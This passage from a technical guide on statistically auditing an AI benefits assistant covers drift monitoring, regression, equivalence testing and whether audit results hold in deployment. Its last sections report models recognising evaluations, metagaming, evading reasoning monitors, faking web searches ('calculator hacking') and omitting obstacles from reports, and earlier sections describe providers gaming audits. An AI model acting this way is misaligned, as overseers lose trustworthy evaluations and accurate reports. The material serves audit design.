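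Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule in their study of 189 endpoints. They reported a change only if the difference between two consecutive 24-hour periods was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This makes false alarms unlikely, but they do not report a false-alarm rate. The rule could miss a slow drift because it compares each day only with the day before, so an auditor should also compare new responses with those from the original audit.

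The kind of betting score used to stop an audit early can also limit false alarms. Suppose a border input gives "A" and "B" equally often, and the auditor bets that the share of "A" has risen to 70%. The score starts at 1, and each "A" multiplies it by 1.4 and each "B" by 0.6. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this kind of score for monitoring with no end date, because the chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 20 is at most 5% however long the monitoring runs. If an update makes the assistant always answer "A", the score passes 20 after nine answers.

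*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the compromise in choosing a threshold as controlling false alarms while minimizing the delay in detection. Raising the threshold to 100 would reduce the false-alarm risk to 1%, but the auditor would need 14 answers instead of nine.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the unchanged service behaves. If the share of "A" is really 65% when the server is busy, the score tends to rise, reaching 20 after about 75 answers on average, even though the model hasn't changed. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a similar failure with real forecasting data, where one type of detector with a theoretical guarantee raised an alarm in all 135 runs. It recommends publishing how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data. The benefits auditor could run the monitor for a few weeks before relying on it, though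 a silent update during that time would distort the baseline.

### Providers that treat test queries differently

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them with the audited model and serve a different model to everyone else. The prompt "x", sent every hour, is easy to recognise, and so is a fixed list of 200 questions that one account sends 20 times each. Zhu and colleagues designed their test partly to avoid this problem, using ordinary user questions and sending each one only once. They have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

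The auditor can make it harder for the provider to treat monitoring questions specially by keeping them private, drawing them from real enquiries and spreading them over time and accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend similar precautions but conclude that no query-based test can defeat a provider that has optimized against it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such a provider would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is a reason to expect cheating to be uncommon, but the auditor still cannot bound how often it happens.

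### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can commit to keeping a version unchanged or to announcing every change in advance. Many providers already sell versions with dated names, which customers commonly treat as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how much stays the same under such a name, using the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration that served them. From March to May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes from six GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model names, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

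The result shows that customers cannot use the code to confirm that they are reaching the audited configuration. It does not show that the weights changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface omits it. A useful contract would list what the provider promises to keep fixed, including the system prompt and default settings, and require notice before any of it changes.

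Cryptographic proofs would make the auditor less dependent on the provider's word. The provider commits to a set of weights, then proves with each answer that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues consider this too slow for busy services. One system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Another, TOPLOC, is much faster because it uses a hash designed to stay similar when the underlying numbers differ slightly. Both systems require the provider to take part.

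Attested hardware can be used to check the model's configuration rather than its calculations. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of the processor, which records the weights and serving software when it starts. The hardware issues a signed report of what is running, and a key tied to that report signs every answer. The benefits auditor would store the report from the audit, and anyone could later check whether new answers come from the same configuration. Variation between runs would not matter, because the check doesn't compare outputs.

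Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the stronger option, but they acknowledge that commercial AI services lack the key-management systems it needs. It also doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation process. The attestation report covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the benefits assistant looks up payment rates in an outside database, someone could enter a wrong rate there without changing the report.

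## Testing a new version against the audited one

Providers announce many updates in advance. If the supplier of the benefits assistant offers a new version, the auditor already knows about the change and doesn't need the methods for detecting silent updates. The agency wants to know whether the new version is about as good as the certified one.

Software engineers call this regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. For an assistant whose outputs vary, it takes five steps:

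1. Keep the 200 questions, the marking standard and the grader exactly as they were in the audit.
2. Declare a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that the agency would accept, before seeing any output from the new version.
3. Run every question 20 times on each version, alternating between the two over the same days.
4. Calculate a confidence bound on the difference between the failure rates and compare it with the margin.
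5. Read the answers to the questions whose results changed.

Alternating between the two versions exposes both to the same server loads and retrieved documents. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the auditor has to use the 4,000 saved outputs, and any difference may then be partly due to the change of date.

A new grader could easily change the score enough to hide the effect of an update. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text. The score for the same outputs on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

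Suppose the audited version fails 120 of its 4,000 runs and the new one fails 132, so the failure rates are 3.0% and 3.3%. On a fixed list, the standard error of the difference is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p_{\text{old}}(1-\bar p_{\text{old}})+\bar p_{\text{new}}(1-\bar p_{\text{new}})}{NR}}$$

where *N* is the number of questions and *R* the number of runs of each. Here it is 0.39 percentage points. The 95% upper bound on the increase is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.39, or 0.94 points, so the new version passes if the agency declared a margin of 1 point. The exact bound on its own failure rate is 3.8%, which also keeps it under the agency's 4% limit.

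### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A difference between two versions that is not statistically significant does not show that they perform equally well, although it is common to report it that way. Suppose the auditor runs each question once per version, and the old version fails 6 questions and the new one 10. The difference of 2 percentage points is not significant, but its standard error is also about 2 points, so the new version could plausibly fail 5 points more often than the old one.

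An ordinary significance test assumes that the versions are the same unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. Fewer runs provide less evidence, so a provider who wants to report "no significant difference" can make that result more likely by testing less.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by at least the margin *m*. The standard method is two one-sided tests, known as TOST. If *d* is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the auditor declares the versions equivalent only if both of these hold:

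$$d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < m \qquad\text{and}\qquad d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -m$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −*m* and *m*. Each test has a 5% risk of error, and the overall risk is also 5% because the true difference cannot be below −*m* and above *m* at once.

In the example with one run per question, the 90% interval goes from about −1 to 5 points, so the auditor could not declare equivalence within 1 point or even 4. With more runs, a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept. If each question were run 200 times on each version, failure rates of 3.0% and 3.3% would differ significantly, but the interval would be 0.1 to 0.5 points, well inside a 1-point margin.

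### When a one-sided test is better

An equivalence test can also reject an improved version. Suppose the new version fails only 60 of 4,000 runs, half the old version's failure rate. The 90% interval for the difference is then −2.0 to −1.0 percentage points, so the auditor could not declare the versions equivalent within 1 point.

A safety audit usually needs only the first of the two inequalities, which rules out a version that is worse by the margin or more. This non-inferiority test allows any amount of improvement and, with the same number of runs, is easier to pass than a test of both inequalities.

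Equivalence is the right standard when any change would be a problem. For example, a provider may claim that a compressed copy of a model behaves like the original, or an agency may want to keep using old research results that depend on the assistant's error rate. In those cases, even an improvement is evidence that the versions are not interchangeable.

Both tests depend on the margin, which can't be derived from statistics alone. The agency has to decide how many additional wrong answers it would tolerate in return for the update's benefits, such as lower costs or faster replies. If it chooses the margin after seeing the results, it can always find one that the new version meets.

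### How many inputs a margin requires

Singh studied compressed models, whose developers often describe them as nearly identical to the originals. The paper gives a formula for the number of inputs an evaluator needs when both models answer each input once:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong. The value 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%, and 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing if the models are equally accurate. With Singh's median disagreement of 12% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.02², or 1,855 inputs. At the same disagreement rate, 200 inputs support a margin of only about 6 points.

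Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the required number of inputs to 7,420. A true difference of 1 point with a 2-point margin has the same effect, because only 1 point then separates the difference from the margin.

The formula gives too few inputs for an equivalence test. With 1,855 inputs and equally accurate models, each of the two one-sided tests passes 80% of the time. One fails when the new model looks too bad and the other when it looks too good. These failures never coincide, so the chance that both tests pass is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula raises that chance to 80% and the requirement to 2,570 inputs. Singh's figure of 1,855 is right for a non-inferiority test.

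The number of inputs needed depends on how often the models disagree, not directly on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749 inputs by Singh's formula because the compressed models and their originals disagreed on only about 5% of the questions. MMLU, a broader and easier test of knowledge, needs 2,164 because they disagreed on 14%. Comparing the two models input by input also reduces the number needed to 1,855, from the 7,722 required if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated samples.

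Two versions that each fail 3% of the time can disagree on at most 6% of single runs, so the benefits auditor would need fewer inputs than an estimate based on Singh's median. Even then, the smallest margin that a non-inferiority test with 200 questions would support is about 4 percentage points.

### More runs on a fixed list

Singh's calculation treats the inputs as a sample, so it suits a certificate for the generalized failure rate. If the certificate covers only the 200 questions, the auditor can narrow the bound by running each question more often.

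The table shows the smallest margin that a new version would have about an 80% chance of meeting if it and the audited version both fail 3% of the time.

| Runs per question on each version | Margin for non-inferiority | Margin for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 80 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

The original plan of 20 runs is therefore about right for a 1-point margin, but a slightly worse version could fail the test even though it is within the margin. If its true failure rate is 3.5%, for example, it would pass only about 35% of the time. An agency willing to accept such a version should use more runs or declare a wider margin.

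### Changes that the average hides

Suppose the old version always fails six of the 200 questions and the new one always fails six different questions. Both have a failure rate of 3%, so the new version passes any test that compares only average failure rates. But 12 of the 200 results have changed, which is a churn of 6%. Six of these changes are negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. If one of them asks for the deadline for an appeal, claimants who used to get the right date will now get a wrong answer and may miss the deadline.

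Singh found that such cancellation is common. The study used other groups' published results to compare compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model with a test. The median churn was 12%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had exactly equal scores in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% went from wrong to right.

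Readers can rarely check for this in published claims of equivalence. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and software vendors. None came with a margin declared in advance or with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Singh couldn't assess five of them because too little was reported. Ten of the other 11 used enough inputs for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, so missing information was a bigger problem than small tests. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and a sample of 16 can't show how common these omissions are elsewhere.

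Singh recommends that anyone claiming equivalence declare a margin, run the paired test, report churn next to the net change, compare the sample size with the number required, and publish the result for every input. The benefits auditor can do all five and still keep the questions private by publishing results under question numbers.

### Separating churn from chance

When outputs vary, two runs of an unchanged model also disagree. An assistant that fails every question 5% of the time would show a churn of 9.5% against itself if the auditor compared one run with another. The auditor can remove this effect by measuring three disagreement rates, each from pairs of runs of the same question. $D_{\text{between}}$ uses one run from each version, and $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ use two runs from the same version. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the old and new failure probabilities of question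 *i*, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2 = D_{\text{between}} - \frac{D_{\text{old}}+D_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Suppose runs from different versions disagree 5% of the time and runs from the same version disagree 2% of the time. The difference is 3 percentage points. It could come from six of the 200 questions changing from always passing to always failing or the reverse, or from smaller changes on more questions. If nothing had changed, the difference would be close to zero.

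The auditor has to compare the two versions' runs on each question to find out which questions changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index is the change in a score divided by the standard error of the difference, and a change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

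Cacioli tested two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten runs per question at temperature 0.7. The newer model's average score was higher by 1.6 points in the Llama pair and 2.8 in the Qwen pair. Despite its higher average, the newer Qwen model did reliably worse on 254 questions and reliably better on 306.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared these results with a single greedy run per question, the usual way to count negative flips. Greedy scoring missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged (25%) were not reliable. A greedy answer stays the same when the probability of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, but a much smaller shift can change it when two answers are nearly tied.

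Those percentages depend on the index, which Cacioli calculated using one standard error for all the questions in a pair. That standard error was low because most questions were ones that a model nearly always or almost never got right, so a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by two or more in ten about half the time by chance. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance could produce up to 299 apparent deteriorations in the Qwen pair, more than the 254 observed. The paper also gives two inconsistent totals for reliable changes in the Llama pair, 591 and 426. The comparison supports using repeated runs, but the exact error rates of greedy scoring are uncertain.

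The benefits auditor can avoid the shared standard error by applying Fisher's exact test to each question separately. The test gives the probability of seeing an increase in failures at least as large as the one observed if both versions had the same failure rate. If the old version passed a question in all 20 runs, the new one has to fail at least five of its 20 for the increase to be significant at the 5% level. With 200 questions, some would reach that level by luck, so the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to ten failures.

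That leaves a wide range in which a question may well have become worse but the evidence is weak. A practical approach is to run a question another 20 times on each version after five failures, and to base the decision on the new runs alone. A person should also read the failed answers, since how dangerous a single piece of advice is may matter more than how often it appears.

### Separate limits for groups of questions

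Changes often concentrate in one subject. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. An agency that looked only at the average would have missed these changes.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that organisations group their test inputs by type of risk, set a threshold for each group, and block any update that misses a threshold. They tried this on several Claude models using 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Database and login tasks were mostly stable from one model to another, while tasks that required a strict data format varied more. The trial was small and they set the thresholds by intuition; they list the number of runs and the choice of thresholds as open problems.

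Suppose 40 of the 200 benefits questions concern appeals, and an update raises their failure rate from 1% to 6%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by only 1 point, which is within a 2-point margin. A separate limit for appeals would catch the increase. But 40 questions with 20 runs each support a margin no tighter than about 2 points. The agency should therefore set separate limits for the few groups where mistakes do the most harm, and give those groups extra runs.

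### Predicting which inputs will get worse

A reliable warning sign for negative flips would let an operator send risky questions to a person or back to the old model. It could also work on real enquiries outside the test list. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for such a sign across six updates of small open models, using six tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

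The study compared two kinds of signal, the new model's confidence in its own answer and measures of how far the update shifted the model's behaviour. One such measure compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between versions helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, but the best signal also depended on the update. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one.

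Even the better results weakened under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence separated flips from other answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. That calculation included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and an operator in live use would not know which those were. Over all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

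Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In the best of the three cases they highlight, this caught five of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no clear gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

Calculating most of the signals requires access to a model's internal values, which a customer of a closed service does not have. The negative flips came from single greedy answers, which have the drawbacks that Cacioli describes. For now, an auditor has no sound basis for skipping any of the 200 questions after an update, and rerunning them all 20 times costs only about $20.

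### Changes in wording and content

Pass-or-fail marks miss changes that leave an answer acceptable. After an update, the assistant might still give the right deadline but stop mentioning that free legal help is available. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for free text called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It can compare two prompts on one model or, as here, two versions on one prompt:

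1. Draw the same number of answers from each version.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculate the similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of old answers in one set, and those between an old and a new answer in another.
4. Measure how much the two sets differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
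5. Run a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between versions, to get a *p*-value.

The first set shows how much the old version's answers vary among themselves, so ordinary variation between runs does not count as a change. In one test, Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. Asking it to act as a doctor had no significant effect, while asking it to act as a comedian did. The results for smaller models were less orderly.

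For 200 questions, the Bonferroni correction sets the *p*-value threshold for each question at 0.025%, which the method can't reach with fewer than 3,999 shuffles. Shuffling reuses the answers already collected, so more shuffles add computing time but no model calls.

Rauba and colleagues stress that a non-significant result means only that the chosen measure of similarity detected no shift in meaning. That measure may also miss the differences that matter most, because "appeal within one month" and "appeal within two months" are similar sentences even though only one is right. The results also depended on which embedding model was used. The benefits auditor can use the test to decide which answers a person should read, but should use the marked results to decide on the update.

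### Small changes that add up

If the auditor compares each new version only with the one before it, small increases in the assistant's failure rate can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, if the agency allows an increase of up to 2 percentage points per update, five updates could each stay within the limit and still raise the failure rate from 3% in the certified version to 13%. Medical statisticians call the same problem "biocreep", where each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was tested against.

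The remedy is to compare every version with the audited one, using the same margin each time. In the example, the second update would fail because it is 4 points worse than the audited version. The auditor should also compare each version with the one before it to see which update caused a decline.

By the fifth update, the provider has probably withdrawn the original model. The auditor then has to rely on the outputs saved from the audit and re-mark them with the current grader. The agency's absolute limit of 4% gives further protection because it stays the same when the assistant changes.

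The chance of error also grows with each comparison. If five updates in a row are each just bad enough to fail, and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one is about 23%. Testing each at the 1% level reduces this to about 5%.

### Authorising updates in advance

When software changes often, reviewing every update from the beginning would be slow, but approving the product once and ignoring later changes would make the approval meaningless. For medical devices, FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer can make changes covered by the plan without submitting a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

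FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and it has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes.

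FDA's 2024 issue of the guidance gives more detail on testing and directly addresses accumulated drift. It recommends that the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance, and compare the modified device with both the original and the most recent version. It also recommends that the impact assessment consider the combined effect of all the changes.

If a change does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. FDA allows another test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This condition matters when outputs vary, because each extra attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

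The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need to submit a new application, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or a court order.

A device built on a commercial language model fits this scheme poorly. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer can describe retraining its own model on new scans from the same type of patient, but it can hardly describe an outside supplier's next model without knowing that model's training or abilities. A plan could still cover changes the manufacturer controls, such as edits to the system prompt, if the supplier agrees to keep the model fixed.

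The benefits agency could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan might let the supplier update payment rates, reword the system prompt or move to new hardware, as long as each changed version passes the non-inferiority test against the audited one. The contract should name who runs the test, so that the supplier cannot repeat it privately.

### When to audit again

A regression test assumes that the old questions and marking standard still fit the assistant. A new audit reviews them, checks the grader against human judgment again and produces a new certificate. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that new model versions, edited prompts and updated reference documents can all change an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the code of the product around it. An agency should therefore agree the triggers for a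 new audit with its supplier beforehand. Reasonable ones would be:

- The supplier replaces the underlying model with one from a new generation or another developer.
- An update does not pass the non-inferiority test against the audited version, or exceeds the limit for an important group of questions, and the agency still wants to use it.
- A change in the law alters the correct answers to several questions.
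- The assistant gets a new task, a new group of users or a new tool, such as access to claimants' files.
- Monitoring detects a change that the supplier cannot explain.
- The grader changes, and re-marking the saved outputs gives noticeably different results.
- A year has passed since the last audit.

A change in the law is easy to overlook because the assistant may not have changed. If the savings limit rises in April, an answer that passed in March is now wrong. The auditor should correct the marking standard and leave the affected questions out of any comparison with the old outputs, since those were right when the assistant gave them. The new certificate should state which version of the rules it applies to.

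## Whether audit results hold in deployment

A statistically exact certificate can still be a poor guide to how often claimants get bad advice. Suppose the benefits assistant passes all 4,000 runs, so the auditor certifies with 95% confidence that its failure rate on the fixed test set is at most 0.075%. In real use, claimants ask different questions, and ask some far more often than others. The system they use may also differ from the one the auditor tested, and the model may respond differently to questions it classifies as tests.

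### Different questions

The certificate gives each of the 200 questions the same weight, 0.5%. If question *i* makes up a share $w_i$ of real traffic and fails with probability $p_i$, the failure rate in use is

$$\sum_i w_i p_i \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{1/N}\right)\times\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the fixed-set failure rate. If no question is more than 20 times as common in use as on the list, so that none exceeds 10% of traffic, the bound rises from 0.075% to 1.5%. The true rate could be that high only if every failure fell on questions that each make up 10% of traffic.

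After 120 failures in 4,000 runs, the same calculation turns a bound of 3.5% into one of 70%, which is useless. A better method is to count how often each question appears in the enquiry logs and divide the 4,000 runs in the same proportions, so that a question making up 10% of traffic gets 400 runs. The exact binomial bound then applies to the failure rate weighted by traffic, because it holds even when outputs have different chances of failing. Rare questions would get very few runs, so the auditor should give extra runs to those where a mistake does serious harm, and report them separately.

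Weights do not help with questions that are missing from the list. If 10% of traffic resembles nothing the auditor tested, the audit alone cannot rule out that the assistant gets all of it wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is then 0.9 × 0.075% + 10%, or about 10.1%. The real rate is probably much lower, but more runs of the 200 questions would reduce only the first term.

A small sample of the untested traffic helps far more. Suppose the auditor draws 300 enquiries at random from the untested 10% and the assistant answers them all correctly. Splitting the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound equally between the tested and untested parts gives an upper bound on the assistant's error rate of 1.2% for the untested part and about 0.2% for all traffic. These bounds rely on someone correctly judging which enquiries resemble a listed question. An enquiry about savings and a foreign pension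 may look like a combination of two tested questions but fall under a rule that neither covers.

### A small rate at a large scale

At a failure rate of 0.075%, a service gives about 750 bad answers a day if it answers a million questions, and nine if it answers 12,000. An agency can therefore set its maximum failure rate according to how many mistakes it could find and correct. If its staff can correct 20 cases a day out of 12,000, the failure rate has to stay below about 0.17%, and certifying that takes roughly 1,800 runs without a failure.

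The total also reveals little about who is affected. Nine unrelated mistakes a day might harm nine people in small ways, but if all nine concern the deadline for one type of appeal, they harm the same kind of claimant every day.

### A different system around the model

Claimants use a complete product, and the model is only one part of it. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot that an unnamed organisation runs in a regulated field. The chatbot searches 84,000 documents for relevant passages and passes them to a fine-tuned model. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% after three rebuilds of the document index in six weeks.

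Paul and Nandy present this as a real deployment, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing the operator. Even with one run per question, chance would produce a rise this large less than 1% of the time. The cause is less certain, because the organisation also edited its prompt templates three times over eight weeks, and Paul and Nandy do not separate the two effects. They also do not give the number of runs per question. A single pass through 500 questions cannot produce 7.1%, because that would be 35.5 wrong answers.

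Their remedy is to have software record a hash of the document collection at the time of the assessment and trigger a new assessment if the hash later changes, even if the model's weights are the same. This check caught the first rebuild. The benefits agency could do the same for its table of payment rates, its system prompt and its list of tools, and rerun the 200 questions whenever a hash changes.

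The same model can also fail at different rates in different products because its instructions differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A certificate based on tests in Codex would therefore understate the omission rate in products without those instructions, and one based on tests without them would overstate the rate in Codex.

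Some faults appear only when the model has a particular tool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. An auditor who tested the model without a browser could not have found this.

Routing and long conversations can also make an audit differ from deployment. If the service sends short questions to a cheap model and long ones to an expensive model, a list of short questions tests only the cheap model. A claimant may also mention a foreign pension in the first message and ask about the savings limit in the twelfth, but the auditor starts every run in a new conversation. To cover such cases, the auditor can add complete conversations to the list and treat each as a single test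 input.

### Lists that the developer knows

A certificate also loses much of its value if the developer knows the 200 questions and trains the model on them. Even without retraining, putting the right answers in the system prompt could be enough to pass every run.

The auditor can test whether the developer gained from seeing the audit questions by writing 400 questions of the same kind, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. Suppose the assistant is later run once on each question and fails 6 of the 200 published ones and 18 of the 200 private ones. If the developer had gained nothing from seeing the published half, a gap at least this large in favour of that half would occur only about 1% of the time.

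Cheating can also begin after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a lender that uses a model to accept or reject loan applicants. A regulator sends the lender a set of queries *S* and uses the answers to estimate μ, the difference in acceptance rates between two groups. The regulator can check later that the lender still gives the same answers to those queries. But the lender can switch to any other model that gives those same answers, perhaps a more profitable one.

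They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate $\hat\mu$ stays accurate whichever of these models the lender chooses:

$$\max_{h\,\in\,\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)} \left|\mu(h)-\hat\mu\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $h^*$ is the audited model, and $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ is the set of permitted models that give the same answers as $h^*$ to every query in *S*. The largest error the regulator will accept is ε.

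Auditing a random sample does not guarantee that the results will hold in deployment. Suppose one group has 200 applicants, and the lender's type of model can accept or reject any combination of them. If the regulator queries 100 at random, its estimate of the group's acceptance rate is probably accurate on the day of the audit. Afterwards, the lender can change its decisions on all the other 100, which may move the rate by as much as 50 percentage points without contradicting any audited answer.

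The regulator can do better if the lender has a narrow choice of models. Suppose the lender must accept everyone above some income cut-off and reject everyone else. The regulator can put 1,000 applicants in order of income and query the middle one, then the middle of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. About ten queries locate the cut-off, and the lender then cannot change any decision on the list without contradicting an earlier answer.

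Yan and Zhang's general procedure works in the same way:

1. Start with every model that the lender might be using.
2. Choose the query that leaves the least work still to do if the lender gives the least helpful answer.
3. Remove the models that disagree with the answer.
4. Stop when the remaining models differ in μ by at most 2ε, and report the midpoint.

The method provably needs as few queries in the worst case as any deterministic method can. The exact calculation is too slow to be practical, but a faster randomised version needs only slightly more queries.

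The guarantee does not apply to the benefits assistant, for two reasons. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that the guarantee assumes the company cannot change its answer if the auditor repeats a query, but an assistant that samples its outputs can give a different answer each time. Yan and Zhang also assume that the auditor knows which models the company could be using. A large language model is so flexible that its answers to 200 questions hardly restrict how a retrained version could answer other questions.

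Later work suggests that the problem is hard to avoid even for simple classifiers. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves lower bounds on how far a company can change its model after an audit, and finds that larger audits and stricter tolerances limit such changes but don't prevent them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that the best way to fake a fair result is to apply an ordinary method for making a model fair, but only to the audited cases. Its experiments adapted four such methods.

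The benefits auditor therefore cannot constrain every later version of the model with 200 questions, however well chosen. The right to return at any time with new questions is a better safeguard.

### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which developers never see the test data (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset with a task, and developers volunteer models for testing on it. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the aim as reducing the risk that developers tune their systems to known benchmarks.

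NIST's programme is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, although NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The first tests use images from quantum physics, genomics and video. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from fitting their models to them, but it does not make the tests representative of other data or tasks.

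Keeping the questions private also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outsiders cannot notice that a question is ambiguous, that the marking standard contains last year's savings limit, or that the list leaves out disabled claimants. A developer that fails cannot easily challenge the result. The agency can restore some scrutiny by having an independent expert review the questions and by publishing the procedure for writing them. It can also publish a hash of the list before the audit and release the questions once it has retired them, so anyone can confirm that it didn't alter the list in between.

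A list of test questions is hard to keep private when the model runs on someone else's servers. NIST asks developers to submit their models, and treats both models and data as controlled information. The benefits auditor, however, has to send each question to the provider 20 times. Unless a contract stops the provider from using those requests, the auditor should assume that the list is secret only for the first audit.

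### Models that recognise a test

Even if the developer has never seen the questions, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported on the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised tests and told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

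Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how recognisable tests are. They took GPT-5.2's work on several standard tests and in real ChatGPT conversations, and asked separate copies of the model which was which. They also used AI monitors to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming (reasoning about how it is being graded or supervised). Replayed conversations are real ones in which the model wrote a new final answer.

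| Material | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copies relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions. The first column measures what the model can work out when asked, so it doesn't show that the model was reasoning about tests during the task. The AIME row is probably the closest to a list of benefits questions. The questions were easy to recognise, but the model showed little sign of being affected by this.

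Later models appear more likely to notice that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) report that it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a clean audit result harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

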